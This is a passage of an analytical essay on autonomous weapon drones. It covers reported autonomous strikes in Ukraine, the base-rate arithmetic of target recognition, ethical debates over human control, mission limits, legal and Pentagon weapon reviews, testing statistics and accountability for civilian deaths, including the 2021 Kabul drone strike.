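The claim that the drone was aiming at the propane tanks is also an inference, based on the training and the location. The drone hit a wall, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, a flying error was the immediate cause of the three deaths, and perfect recognition of propane tanks would not have prevented them.

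In the strike reported in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), the software at most compared a picture with a category. That is less than interpreting the laws of war, which analysts told Semafor the strike leaves to machines. The legal question of whether anyone may attack a petrol station in a city arose before the drone took off. Local authorities say the Russian tests around Zaporizhzhia, which began in May, have been aimed at petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites.

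Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". According to the Ukrainian account, they had also selected the station, or at least its surroundings. An artillery officer who shells a petrol station doesn't select a victim either. The software probably chose only which part of the station to hit, and the people nearby were in danger as soon as someone chose the place. The case shows how software can make the final choice on a route that people set. It provides little evidence about whether software can tell soldiers from civilians, because nobody seems to have given the software that task.

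### The test near Bakhmut

Software played a much larger role in a test that Ukrainian forces reportedly carried out around mid-2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. New Scientist reported the test on 10 June 2026, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

By his account, a military unit launched ten small four-rotor drones towards the front. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which software searched the area and attacked what it found. The operators had no link to the drones and no video from them. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The unit later sent piloted drones to look at the area, and he described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

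HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* ("Terminators at the Front", 2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not oversee the test himself. No recording shows the drones hitting anyone. People inferred the deaths from what the piloted drones' cameras showed afterwards. That stretch of front was heavily contested, so shells or other drones could have killed the same soldiers. Pictures of the area from just before the launch would strengthen the inference, but nobody has published any.

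Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't. The government's rules forbid AI from completing an attack without a person, so officials have a reason to stay silent whether or not the story is true. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in telling it, because his company makes drones and he said that officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax those rules. Neither motive shows that he is wrong, and he was in a good position to know what his equipment could do. But Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* ("Pilotless Autonomous Drones Destroy Occupiers in Ukraine for the First Time", 2026) goes too far in calling the casualties confirmed, because the claim comes from him alone and he was describing an event that others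 ran.

If his description is accurate, the commander decided to kill anything the software recognised in a certain area. The law of war protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. With no video, nobody can say whether the two soldiers were fighting, hiding or trying to surrender. Small Wars Journal warns that such attacks may leave no operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were able to make their findings because some drones failed to explode.

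The evidence for earlier claims is even weaker. In 2021 UN experts suggested that the Kargu-2, a Turkish four-rotor drone, might have attacked autonomously in Libya in 2020, but nobody confirmed a death. Reports in 2023 described Ukrainian drones that found and hit vehicles without human help, with no reported deaths.

### Five military vehicles among 200 civilian ones

Near Bakhmut, the drones were apparently searching a front line where most people were soldiers. Software that works well enough there can do great harm in places with more civilians, even if it recognises objects equally well in both.

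Suppose an area holds 5 military vehicles and 200 civilian ones. The software flags 95% of the military vehicles as targets and mistakenly flags 5% of the civilian ones.

- Military vehicles flagged: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- Civilian vehicles flagged: 200 × 0.05 = 10

On average the software produces 14.75 candidates, of which 10 (68%) are civilian. If the drone attacks the first match it comes across, it will hit a civilian vehicle about two times in three.

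A manufacturer could still truthfully call this software 95% accurate, because it classifies 95% of the 205 vehicles correctly. That figure describes all the vehicles, most of which are civilian and which the software rightly leaves alone. A commander needs to know something else, namely how likely a flagged vehicle is to be military, and this depends on what else is in the area:

| Civilian vehicles in the area | Military vehicles flagged (of 5) | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of candidates |
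|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 20 | 4.75 | 1 | 17% |
| 200 | 4.75 | 10 | 68% |
| 2,000 | 4.75 | 100 | 95% |

The software is the same in every row. A trial on a range with equal numbers of tanks and lorries would give the result in the first row, which is one reason test results need careful reading. With 200 civilian vehicles present, keeping the civilian share of flagged vehicles to 5% would require the software to flag only one civilian vehicle in 800 while still finding 95% of the military ones.

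People can instead raise the threshold so that the software flags only the clearest matches. If it then finds 60% of the military vehicles and flags 0.5% of the civilian ones, it produces three correct candidates and one wrong one, and misses two military vehicles. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many civilians to endanger for each military vehicle found. A second look at each candidate is of limited help, because a lorry carrying pipes still resembles a rocket launcher.

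The arithmetic does not show that people are better than machines, because a soldier with the same error rates would make the same share of mistakes. People have an advantage only when they can use other evidence, such as children climbing down from the lorry or a driver stopping to buy bread. Software could use some of this evidence too if its developers had thought of it.

Even a correct match may not be a lawful target, a harder problem that the example also leaves out. The military vehicle may be an ambulance. People are even harder to distinguish, since a civilian who takes up arms may look no different from one who has not. Better cameras would help with one obstacle Heyns listed, poor sensors, but not with the other two, machines' inability to understand context and the difficulty of putting the legal meaning of "civilian" and "combatant" into code.

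### Moral limits as settings

David Omand, who ran the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ from 1996 to 1997, once shared these doubts. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission on armed drones, which questioned whether autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from combatants or judge whether harm to civilians was proportionate. In 2026 he told The Guardian that he had changed his mind. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg reports the interview in detail.

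Omand now thinks that software can weigh the considerations a human drone operator weighs, including whether the target is legitimate, whether the drone has identified it correctly, and whether civilians will die. He divides these into six variables. Before each mission, a person would rate the importance of each variable and enter facts such as the expected percentage of civilians near the target. The drone would act within those limits while a person supervised it without approving every attack. He argues that the ethics armed forces already use can be put into a form a machine can apply, so nobody needs to invent a new one.

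His main reason is speed. When seconds count, he expects relying on people to cause much more harm to civilians, and he thinks the resulting system could make ethically better decisions than a person would. The argument is plausible for a ship under missile attack, but much less so for a drone that has time to circle.

His proposal addresses the problem in the vehicle example if the operator enters the true mix of 5 military and 200 civilian vehicles. The software can then calculate that a flagged vehicle has only a 32% chance of being military, and a sensible limit would forbid the attack. But if the operator believes that half the vehicles are military, the software will put the chance at 95% and attack, although the real chance is still 32%. The limit therefore depends on an estimate that someone made before take-off, which, like a stored coordinate, goes out of date while the drone is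 flying.

Chris Cole, who directs the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called Omand's position absurd and dangerous. He said that AI only processes data and cannot tell civilians from combatants or judge whether a loss of life is proportionate. His claim about telling civilians from combatants is too sweeping, because software can often tell a tank from a bus, and people also get some of the difficult cases wrong. His objection about proportionality is harder to answer, because Omand's operator would have to decide how many civilian deaths a given military advantage justifies before anybody had seen the target. The old American cut-off value for civilian deaths was also fixed in advance, but exceeding it sent the decision to a more senior person, whereas in Omand's system the number would determine whether the drone attacks.

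Omand has held senior posts in defence companies and advises a firm that invests in cybersecurity, and Cole campaigns against armed drones.

### The dignity objection

Omand and Cole disagree about what machines can do. Other critics would object even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than any soldier. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may be more precise than human-controlled weapons and better at following the law, then ask whether anything is still wrong with them.

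The critics find little support in the law of war, which has the practical aim of reducing suffering once peace has failed. It applies the same rules to both sides, whoever started the war, because if the rules favoured the just side, each side would claim to be just and ignore its duties. Some legal scholars argue on similarly practical grounds that if machines cause less harm than soldiers and someone is still accountable for them, the law should permit them and might even require them.

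A common objection to letting an aircraft select its target appeals to human dignity. It holds that a machine treats the people it kills as objects because it cannot understand what a life is worth, and that only someone capable of moral judgment may decide to kill. The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a related argument that justice depends on human reasoning, so people cannot hand it over to an automatic process.

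Shany and Shereshevsky see a difficulty in both versions. People wrote the software and people decided to launch the drone. If the attack is lawful and the target legitimate, it is not obvious how their decision differs from a soldier's decision to fire. The soldier may never see the enemy, and may be firing at coordinates that a distant headquarters found with software. An artillery gunner does not consider the humanity of the people his barrage kills either. If dignity rules out autonomous weapons for this reason, it seems to rule out much of modern war too.

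The objection can survive this reply only in a narrower form. In the artillery attack, somebody considered the particular target and decided to fire on it. When software selects the target, the people who wrote and launched it decided only on a type of target. A defender of the dignity objection can say that someone owes the person who dies a judgment on that particular case. This also explains why a fixed-coordinate strike on a radar station may be acceptable when a search of the valley is not, although neither drone understands what it destroys.

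Another argument for human control is that soldiers sometimes feel compassion for an enemy and spare people whom the law allows them to kill. Shany and Shereshevsky think this argument has merit, and they point out that the UN Human Rights Committee has mentioned human compassion in discussing autonomous weapons and the right to life. But soldiers also feel anger and fear, and some are cruel, whereas a machine would not kill to avenge a friend. Whether emotion saves more people in war than it kills is an empirical question that nobody has answered.

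### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky add that the law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, so soldiers can choose to hold fire. They warn that autonomous weapons may "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized". Such a drone could obey every rule and still make war harsher, because no one would be there to use less force than the rules allow. They regard the freedom to refrain as essential to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war.

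George Orwell described holding his fire in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier ran along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, so a machine could have shot him while following the law perfectly.

One reply is that people can program restraint. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law, and Omand's operator could set even stricter limits, for example by forbidding attacks on anyone running away. This would save some of the people a merciful soldier would spare, and it would do so every time, whereas a soldier's mercy can depend on his mood. But planners can only write rules for cases they have thought of, and nobody would have thought of a man holding up his trousers.

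Soldiers' freedom to hold fire is also limited. A soldier who refuses a lawful order to fire may face punishment, so much of that freedom belongs to commanders. A commander can still decide not to launch the drone, but that decision covers the whole search. After launch, the commander cannot choose to spare a particular lorry, because nobody knows that the drone has found it. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore define control as a person's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during the attack itself. A fixed-coordinate strike would not meet this demanding definition either once the drone was out of contact, although the officer who approved the strike had an opportunity to spare the radar station.

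The most serious reply is that machines might kill fewer civilians. If human crews killed ten civilians in every 100 strikes and machines would kill six, keeping the crews would mean four more deaths per 100 strikes, and those four civilians would gain nothing from a soldier's freedom to show mercy to someone else. Shany and Shereshevsky say that their argument sets a higher standard for practical justifications of this kind, but it is hard to say how much higher. Few people would give up human choice if doing so saved only one life in 10,000 strikes, but most would if machines spared nearly everyone. No one has reliable figures for civilian deaths under crews or machines, so whether machines would save lives is for now as speculative as whether soldiers would show mercy.

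Shany and Shereshevsky object less strongly to software that only recommends targets, because a person can still decline a recommendation for any reason, including pity. How much this weakens their objection depends on whether the person has the time and confidence to refuse, and evidence about automation bias suggests that many people would not refuse.

Their argument also assumes that commanders want to obey the law. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* does not consider such weapons necessarily unlawful or unethical, and sees the gravest danger as governments deliberately using them against civilians. Human choice does not reliably protect civilians from such a government. UN investigators have documented how Russian operators hunted civilians with small piloted drones in Kherson, a Ukrainian city close to the front. But a government needs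 soldiers willing to attack civilians with crewed weapons, and some may refuse. It needs far fewer soldiers if drones select their own targets, and it would have no reason to install Omand's limits.

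## Limits and tests set before a mission

When a drone selects its own target and has no link, people can control it only through what they arranged before launch. Commanders can limit where, when and against what it may act on a particular mission. Governments can also review and test the type of weapon before any commander receives it.

### Limits on a mission

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, divides control into limits on the weapon, control of the place where it operates, and supervision by people. Boulanin and colleagues argue that users need "reasonable certainty" about what the weapon will do in that place. Without supervision, that certainty has to come from limits on the weapon and the choice of place.

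Some argue that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because anything in the search area that fits the target description is in danger from then on. A commander who sends a drone to search a valley for rocket launchers would therefore have to judge the risk to everyone it might find there. On another view, the attack begins only when the software detects or selects something, which means the legal duties arise when no person is involved.

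Limits on target type work best for things that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, because their status does not change from hour to hour. A bridge may be a lawful target only while an army is using it, and software can recognise the bridge without detecting who is using it. In the valley, a rule that the drone may attack only launchers should spare buses and houses, but it does not protect a lorry that resembles a launcher, a family sheltering beside a real one, or a crew trying to surrender. People's legal protection can change from one moment to the next, so Boulanin and colleagues think weapons aimed at people would probably need closer human control in all circumstances.

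A smaller search area exposes fewer people, but it reduces the share of mistakes only if the commander knows where the targets are. In the earlier example of 5 military and 200 civilian vehicles, 68% of the vehicles the software flagged were civilian. Suppose the commander cuts the radius of a circular search area from 10 km to 2 km, which leaves a twenty-fifth of the area. If the civilian vehicles are evenly spread, 8 remain. If good intelligence places all five military vehicles in the smaller circle, the software flags 4.75 military vehicles and 0.4 civilian ones on average, and the civilian share falls to 8%. Without that intelligence, the smaller circle will probably contain the same mix as the larger one, and the share stays at 68%.

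A time limit ends the search before the information it relies on becomes too old. At the site where a civilian arrives every ten hours on average, stopping after one hour instead of five cuts the chance of an arrival from 39% to about 10%. A time limit cannot make up for information that was already old at launch.

Limiting the number of attacks caps the harm from faulty software but does not make any single attack more accurate. If 68% of candidate vehicles are civilian, three attacks will hit about two civilian vehicles on average, and one attack will hit about 0.7. A drone that explodes on impact can attack only once, but a commander who launches ten has allowed ten attacks.

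Planners can try to keep the weapon away from civilians by choosing an empty area or storing no-strike zones around schools and hospitals. They can also try to keep civilians out, with exclusion zones at sea and in the air or with fences and warnings on land. Stored zones protect only the sites that the data identify correctly, and in Minab the American target data still listed the school as a military facility. Fences and warnings work only if people see and obey them. Armies have long marked and fenced minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures failed to protect civilians, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. Keeping civilians out also does not protect wounded or surrendering soldiers.

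Automatic deactivation makes the drone stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves its permitted area, exceeds its time limit or detects a fault. It may not trigger if false satellite signals lead the drone off course, because the drone may calculate that it is still inside its area. It also does not trigger when the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, because the software registers a match, not a fault. Planners also have to consider where an armed drone will come down if it deactivates.

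A fixed-coordinate strike allows only one attack on one point. Planners can also set a time limit, so that the drone abandons the attack if, for example, headwinds delay it past the hour when the site is normally empty.

Boulanin and colleagues found no single combination of limits that suits every mission, and they expect most missions to need human supervision as well. They would omit supervision only when the weapon attacks objects in places where the other limits make users reasonably certain that no protected person is at risk. An enemy can jam the communications link, so planners who rely on supervision still need limits that would be adequate without it.

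### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review any new weapon it studies, develops, acquires or adopts, and to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. For the drone in the valley, reviewers would ask whether users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. They might approve it for use against ships on the open sea but not against vehicles near a town.

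Boulanin and colleagues want lawyers to advise engineers while the design can still change. If a drone has no setting for the size of its search area, a lawyer who first sees the finished product can only object to the omission. An early review can also establish how much human control the weapon will need. Software that keeps learning after activation is especially hard to review, because it may later behave differently from the version the lawyers examined.

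Each state reviews its own weapons. Article 36 does not require a state to publish the result, and no international body checks it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, add that criteria may differ between states, or within one state over time. A weapon that fails a review today could later pass unmodified if officials change the policy.

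### The American senior review

The United States is not bound by Article 36, but its own policy requires legal reviews of new weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons. This is the January 2023 procedure. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

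Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, joined by the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A working group of specialists, including lawyers and testers, advises the officials.

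At the development stage, the officials check the design and the plans for testing. They must verify, for example, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended and that, if it cannot, it will stop or request further input from an operator. A drone without a communications link cannot request input, so it can only stop. Before operational use, the officials must verify that tests have shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, that operators have adequate training, and that lawyers have completed their review.

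The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four groups of systems from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, provided they have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, by firing at objects and not at people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by firing at objects;
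- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Of the four reference missions, only the one with on-board target selection would normally need the senior review. A drone sent to fixed coordinates is exempt because a person selected the target, even though nobody can recall the drone. A drone that usually waits for an operator to choose a target is not exempt if it can be switched to selecting targets by itself. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and officials must document why the exemption applies. The directive does not cover mines.

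An approval covers a weapon as officials reviewed it. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside that approval. Somebody has to decide whether they have. If a drone approved for a desert valley receives new recognition software and goes to a wooded one, an investigator should ask who decided whether it needed a new review.

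The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive doesn't define urgency. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* addresses this power under the heading "Notification of waivers". Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said very little about which weapons have gone through it.

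### What 300 clean trials show

The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but does not give an error rate that would be acceptable. Suppose testers run 300 independent trials, each of which gives the drone a real opportunity to attack something it should not, and it never does. If the true rate of wrongful attacks is *p* per trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open, testers set this chance to 5%:

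(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099

They can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. A rate just under that would still mean nearly ten wrongful attacks in 1,000 missions that offered the same opportunity. Lower rates take far more trials to demonstrate:

| Rate that testers want to rule out | Trials needed if all are clean | Trials needed if one goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
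| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Even a weapon with an acceptable error rate will often fail such a test. If a drone's true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the rate testers want to rule out, it has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a mistake.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers show the software 30 different scenes ten times each, it may simply give the same answer every time. The 300 results then amount to little more than 30, which support only the claim that the rate is below about 10%.

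Trials held before a software update tested a version that is no longer in use. The US Department of Defense requires fresh testing of changes and encourages simulation, which lets engineers rerun thousands of cases quickly. But a simulation contains only the situations that someone thought to include. The department also wants software that engineers can reprogram rapidly when they discover unwanted behaviour. Each correction may introduce a new error, so a weapon that is corrected often needs frequent retesting. US Senator Gallego (2026) has asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the revised directive shortens testing.

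Trials can miss a weakness that appears mainly in terrain where few of them took place. Suppose the software never errs in open country but attacks wrongly in 10% of trials in towns, and only 15 of the 300 trials take place in towns. The chance that all 300 trials pass without a wrongful attack is 0.9^15, or about 21%. A commander who then uses the drone in a town may believe that the error rate is below 1% when it is 10%.

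Enemy deception is harder to allow for, because the calculation depends on cases in war resembling those in the trials. An enemy looks for a rare case that the software gets wrong and then repeats it. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which researchers tricked image-recognition software into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Even when the software recognizes a radar correctly, an enemy can exploit this by moving the radar next to a school or hospital. The Pentagon requires tests against opponents who adapt, but testers can try only the tricks they know or can invent.

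### Certification instead of control

Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks certification is a better goal than human control during the attack. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification".

Cummings begins her case with how badly people decide under pressure. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a different controller on the same aircraft was talking to the fighters and did not know about the clearance. One investigation counted 130 human errors. People were in control throughout, but Cummings doubts that such control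 is meaningful when a person has seconds to decide, too much information and a fear of being shot down.

She would require two certifications. First, a senior person would certify that the target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it remains so. Second, the makers and the military would have to prove that the weapon can identify and attack such targets better than people would in similar circumstances, and that it can respond to changes and respect the rules of engagement. She thinks that the Tomahawk missile meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets but that these are only a small percentage of all targets. In 2019 she wrote that computer vision was far too unreliable for moving or newly discovered targets, and that engineers did not know how to test it for errors. Recognition software has improved since then, but engineers cannot tell from a higher average score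 where the remaining errors lie.

Cummings also wants to end the legal protection that American weapons makers have against claims for battlefield accidents. This would give companies a reason to look for failures before the buyer finds them.

Cummings's proposal works fairly well for a fixed-coordinate strike, because the person who certifies the radar station is making a judgment about that particular attack. It does not prevent errors in the target information, as she concedes in the case of the Chinese embassy bombing in Belgrade, where the weapon worked but people had chosen the wrong target. To guard against another strike like the one at Minab, the certificate would need an expiry date, after which someone would have to check the target again.

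A commander can certify that rocket launchers in a valley are lawful targets, and testers can certify that the software recognises launchers better than crews do. But when software selects the target, neither certificate covers the particular attack, because nobody has checked whether the object is actually a lorry carrying pipes, or who is standing beside it. Boulanin and colleagues therefore insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace measures that let users judge a specific attack.

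Cummings could reply that human judgment about each attack has little value if machines judge better. But software with a lower average error rate can still make mistakes that a person would easily avoid, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out. Suppose a crew would wrongly approve attacks on 2% of civilian vehicles and the software on 1%. If their mistakes were independent, requiring both to agree would cut the rate to 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. In practice the gain would be smaller, because crews tend to defer to software and a good decoy may fool both. Still, requiring both to agree might protect civilians best, and a comparison of crews with machines leaves out that option.

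### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini agree with Cummings that no single form of human control suits every weapon, but they still require human control. They reject the Dutch "wider loop" because it can leave a weapon unrestrained after launch. They also reject a ban on all autonomy in weapons, which would prohibit anti-rocket defences that hardly anyone has challenged.

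They want control to ensure that a person can prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, that a court can hold someone criminally responsible, and that a moral agent makes the decisions about life and death. To decide how much control this takes, they propose "if-then" rules based on three kinds of facts:

- **What the weapon is for:** whether it attacks or defends, whether people planned the target in advance, and whether the target is a person, an occupied vehicle or an empty one.
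- **Where it operates:** above all, whether civilians or friendly forces may be present, and how quickly the surroundings change.
- **How it works:** whether it circles in search of targets, learns from data or coordinates with other weapons in a swarm, all of which make it harder to predict.

Their exception for purely defensive systems, for example, becomes a rule that a supervisor with a veto is enough if the weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are sufficiently structured. A system that shoots down rockets over empty sea could qualify, but the drone in the valley would not, because it is searching for occupied vehicles where civilians may appear. The drone would need L1 or L2 on their five-level scale, so a person would have to select its target.

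That strict requirement also applies by default to any weapon or use that the rules do not mention, and only an international agreement could create an exception. A government that invents a new kind of drone therefore could not claim that it is exempt because the rules do not mention it. The drawbacks are that one reluctant state might block a sensible exception, and that states would still argue over what counts as "sufficiently structured".

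Amoroso and Tamburrini use the term "boxed autonomy" for an arrangement in which limits on area and time replace a person's choice of target. They accept it only when the area is so small and the time so short that the choice of target can still reliably be traced to a person. They treat the British Brimstone missile, which searches a marked area, as a borderline case. An early version had only this autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force urgently ordered a modification that let a person pick out the target with a laser.

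## Finding who is answerable for a death

Amoroso and Tamburrini want investigators to be able to trace the choice of a target to a person. Tracing it does not yet show that the person did anything wrong. A criminal court, a commanding officer and a civil court apply different tests for that, and the person can escape responsibility under all of them even when everyone agrees that the death should not have happened.

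### Five kinds of accountability

| Kind | Who answers | What an accuser must show | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | An individual | The person committed a defined crime with the required state of mind | An honest mistake is seldom a crime |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate committed a crime that the superior knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish | Some person must have committed a crime first |
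| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | The person broke an order or neglected a duty | Commanders decide whether to act |
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces carried out the attack and broke an international obligation | Few courts can hear the claim |
| Maker's liability | A company | A defect in the product caused the death | The law often protects military suppliers |

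The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. A separate crime covers launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An officer who bombs a school believing it is a barracks has not intentionally attacked civilians. Courts differ on whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a conviction. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that it was in 2003, when it convicted a Bosnian Serb general over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have taken this to mean that the accused must have been virtually certain of the result.

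A commander who orders an unlawful attack is individually guilty, while command responsibility applies to superiors who failed to prevent or stop their subordinates' crimes. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I require commanders to prevent, stop and report breaches by the people under them. The Cove proposes these provisions as the legal basis for reviewing strikes that software recommended. They are hard to apply to the software itself because a program cannot commit a crime and so cannot be a guilty subordinate. In the article's ninety-second scenario, the intelligence staff behind the recommendation belong to a partner country, so they are not the Australian commander's subordinates either. The remaining basis for holding the commander responsible is the commander's own decision to rely on those staff.

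Discipline has a lower threshold. American military law punishes dereliction of duty, for which simple negligence can be enough, and commanders can reprimand or remove people without a trial. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military's inquiry found breaches of the law of war, but it also found that the crew had not known they were firing at a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none.

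A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if they disobeyed orders, and nobody has to identify the individual at fault. But a civilian death is not always a violation. If the attackers took all feasible precautions under Article 57 and made a reasonable mistake, the state may have broken no rule. States can also pay compensation without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996, when it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed aboard an airliner that the *Vincennes* had shot down.

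Relatives of the passengers had also sued the companies that built the ship's combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. American law bars claims that arise from the military's combat activities, and the court applied that bar to the companies too.

### The trail in each mission

In the remotely piloted strike, the commander who authorised release made the last decision about the warehouse, unless the commander had delegated that authority to the pilot. Both could know what the camera showed and what analysts told them. The drone's video, the crew's recorded conversation and the weapon log should survive, so an inquiry can often reconstruct the attack second by second. Attempts to prove a culpable state of mind tend to fail. If the sensor operator sincerely called the objects rockets and the others believed it, the recordings will confirm that they made an honest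 mistake.

The fixed-coordinate strike leaves fewer records of the attack, but the decision to make it is better documented. The impact destroys the drone's memory, but copies of the route and the approval should remain at the base. The last decision belongs to the officer who approved the radar station as a target, or to whoever could still have cancelled the launch. That person could have known what was in the target folder, how old it was, and what one more check would have revealed. If the radar moved after take-off, the officer could not have known. An investigator can still ask whether the officer knew that this type of radar moves often, and why the drone was sent on a three-hour flight against it.

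Operator-designated homing leaves a good record of the target the operator chose, but the record may end before impact. Suppose an operator marks an armoured vehicle and jamming cuts the link eight seconds before impact. The ground station should have stored the marked image and the time, but nobody can see whether the drone then hit that vehicle or switched to a passing bus. The operator is answerable for marking the vehicle. If the drone hit the bus, whether anyone is answerable depends on who approved a weapon that continues without a link and what that person knew about its tendency to switch targets.

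When the drone selects its own target, the last human decision is the commander's order to search the valley for launchers. The commander could know the test results, the likely traffic and the age of the intelligence, but not which object the drone would find. The settings and software should survive at the base. The images the software matched to a target usually burn with the drone, unless it transmitted them or failed to explode, as some of the drones around Zaporizhzhia did.

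Suppose a drone kills shepherds sheltering in a hut. If it was flying to stored coordinates, investigators can compare them with the hut's position. If the two match, somebody chose that hut, and the investigators look for the name on the approval. If the drone was searching the valley, the commander can truthfully say that nobody chose the hut, the testers that the software passed its trials, and the engineers that no such hut appeared in the training pictures. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once a drone has lost contact, only what people put into it before launch remains relevant to liability. Those inputs include the target in a fixed-coordinate strike, but only a description of a target in a search.

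Even a clear record of decisions can lead to someone who did little wrong. The officer who approved the coordinates relied on an analyst, who relied on a database, and the error may be an entry that a clerk failed to update years earlier, not knowing it would be used to aim a weapon. In Minab, by the American officials' account, the correction existed but was in a separate system. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others in April 2000. The agency could identify them because someone had worked out the coordinates the bombs flew to. It is less clear that the dismissed officer deserved most of the blame, since several layers of review had missed his mistake.

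### Kabul, 29 August 2021

People watched the target of the American drone strike in Kabul for hours through a live link, discussed it and chose when to fire. This was nearly everything that advocates of human control ask for. General Frank McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, which was responsible for the strike, gave reporters an account of it (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghan civilians at Kabul airport, during the evacuation at the end of the war. In the 36 hours before the strike, American officers received more than 60 reports of further planned attacks. The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six Reapers were watching a compound that analysts linked to the group.

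At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped at the compound, and its occupants received a bag from a man there. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition & Education International, an American aid organisation. The drones followed his car around the city as he picked up passengers and stopped at the organisation's office. They filmed men unloading bags and jugs from the car, and just afterwards, around 11:20, new intelligence indicated that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul. In the afternoon men loaded the boot with containers that the Americans thought held explosives, but the New York Times later reported that they held water.

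At 4:51 p.m. Ahmadi backed the car into the courtyard of his home, about three kilometres from the airport. The strike cell, the team running the attack, reported two adult men and nobody else. To reduce the danger to bystanders, it fired while the car was stationary and set the missile to explode inside it. The missile hit at 4:53, killing Ahmadi and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation that has represented the surviving family, says one of the children was two-year-old Ayat.

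Later analysis found that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause of the large fireball, which had seemed to confirm that the car was carrying explosives. For more than two weeks senior officers defended the strike, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". On 17 September McKenzie called it a tragic mistake and said, "I am fully responsible".

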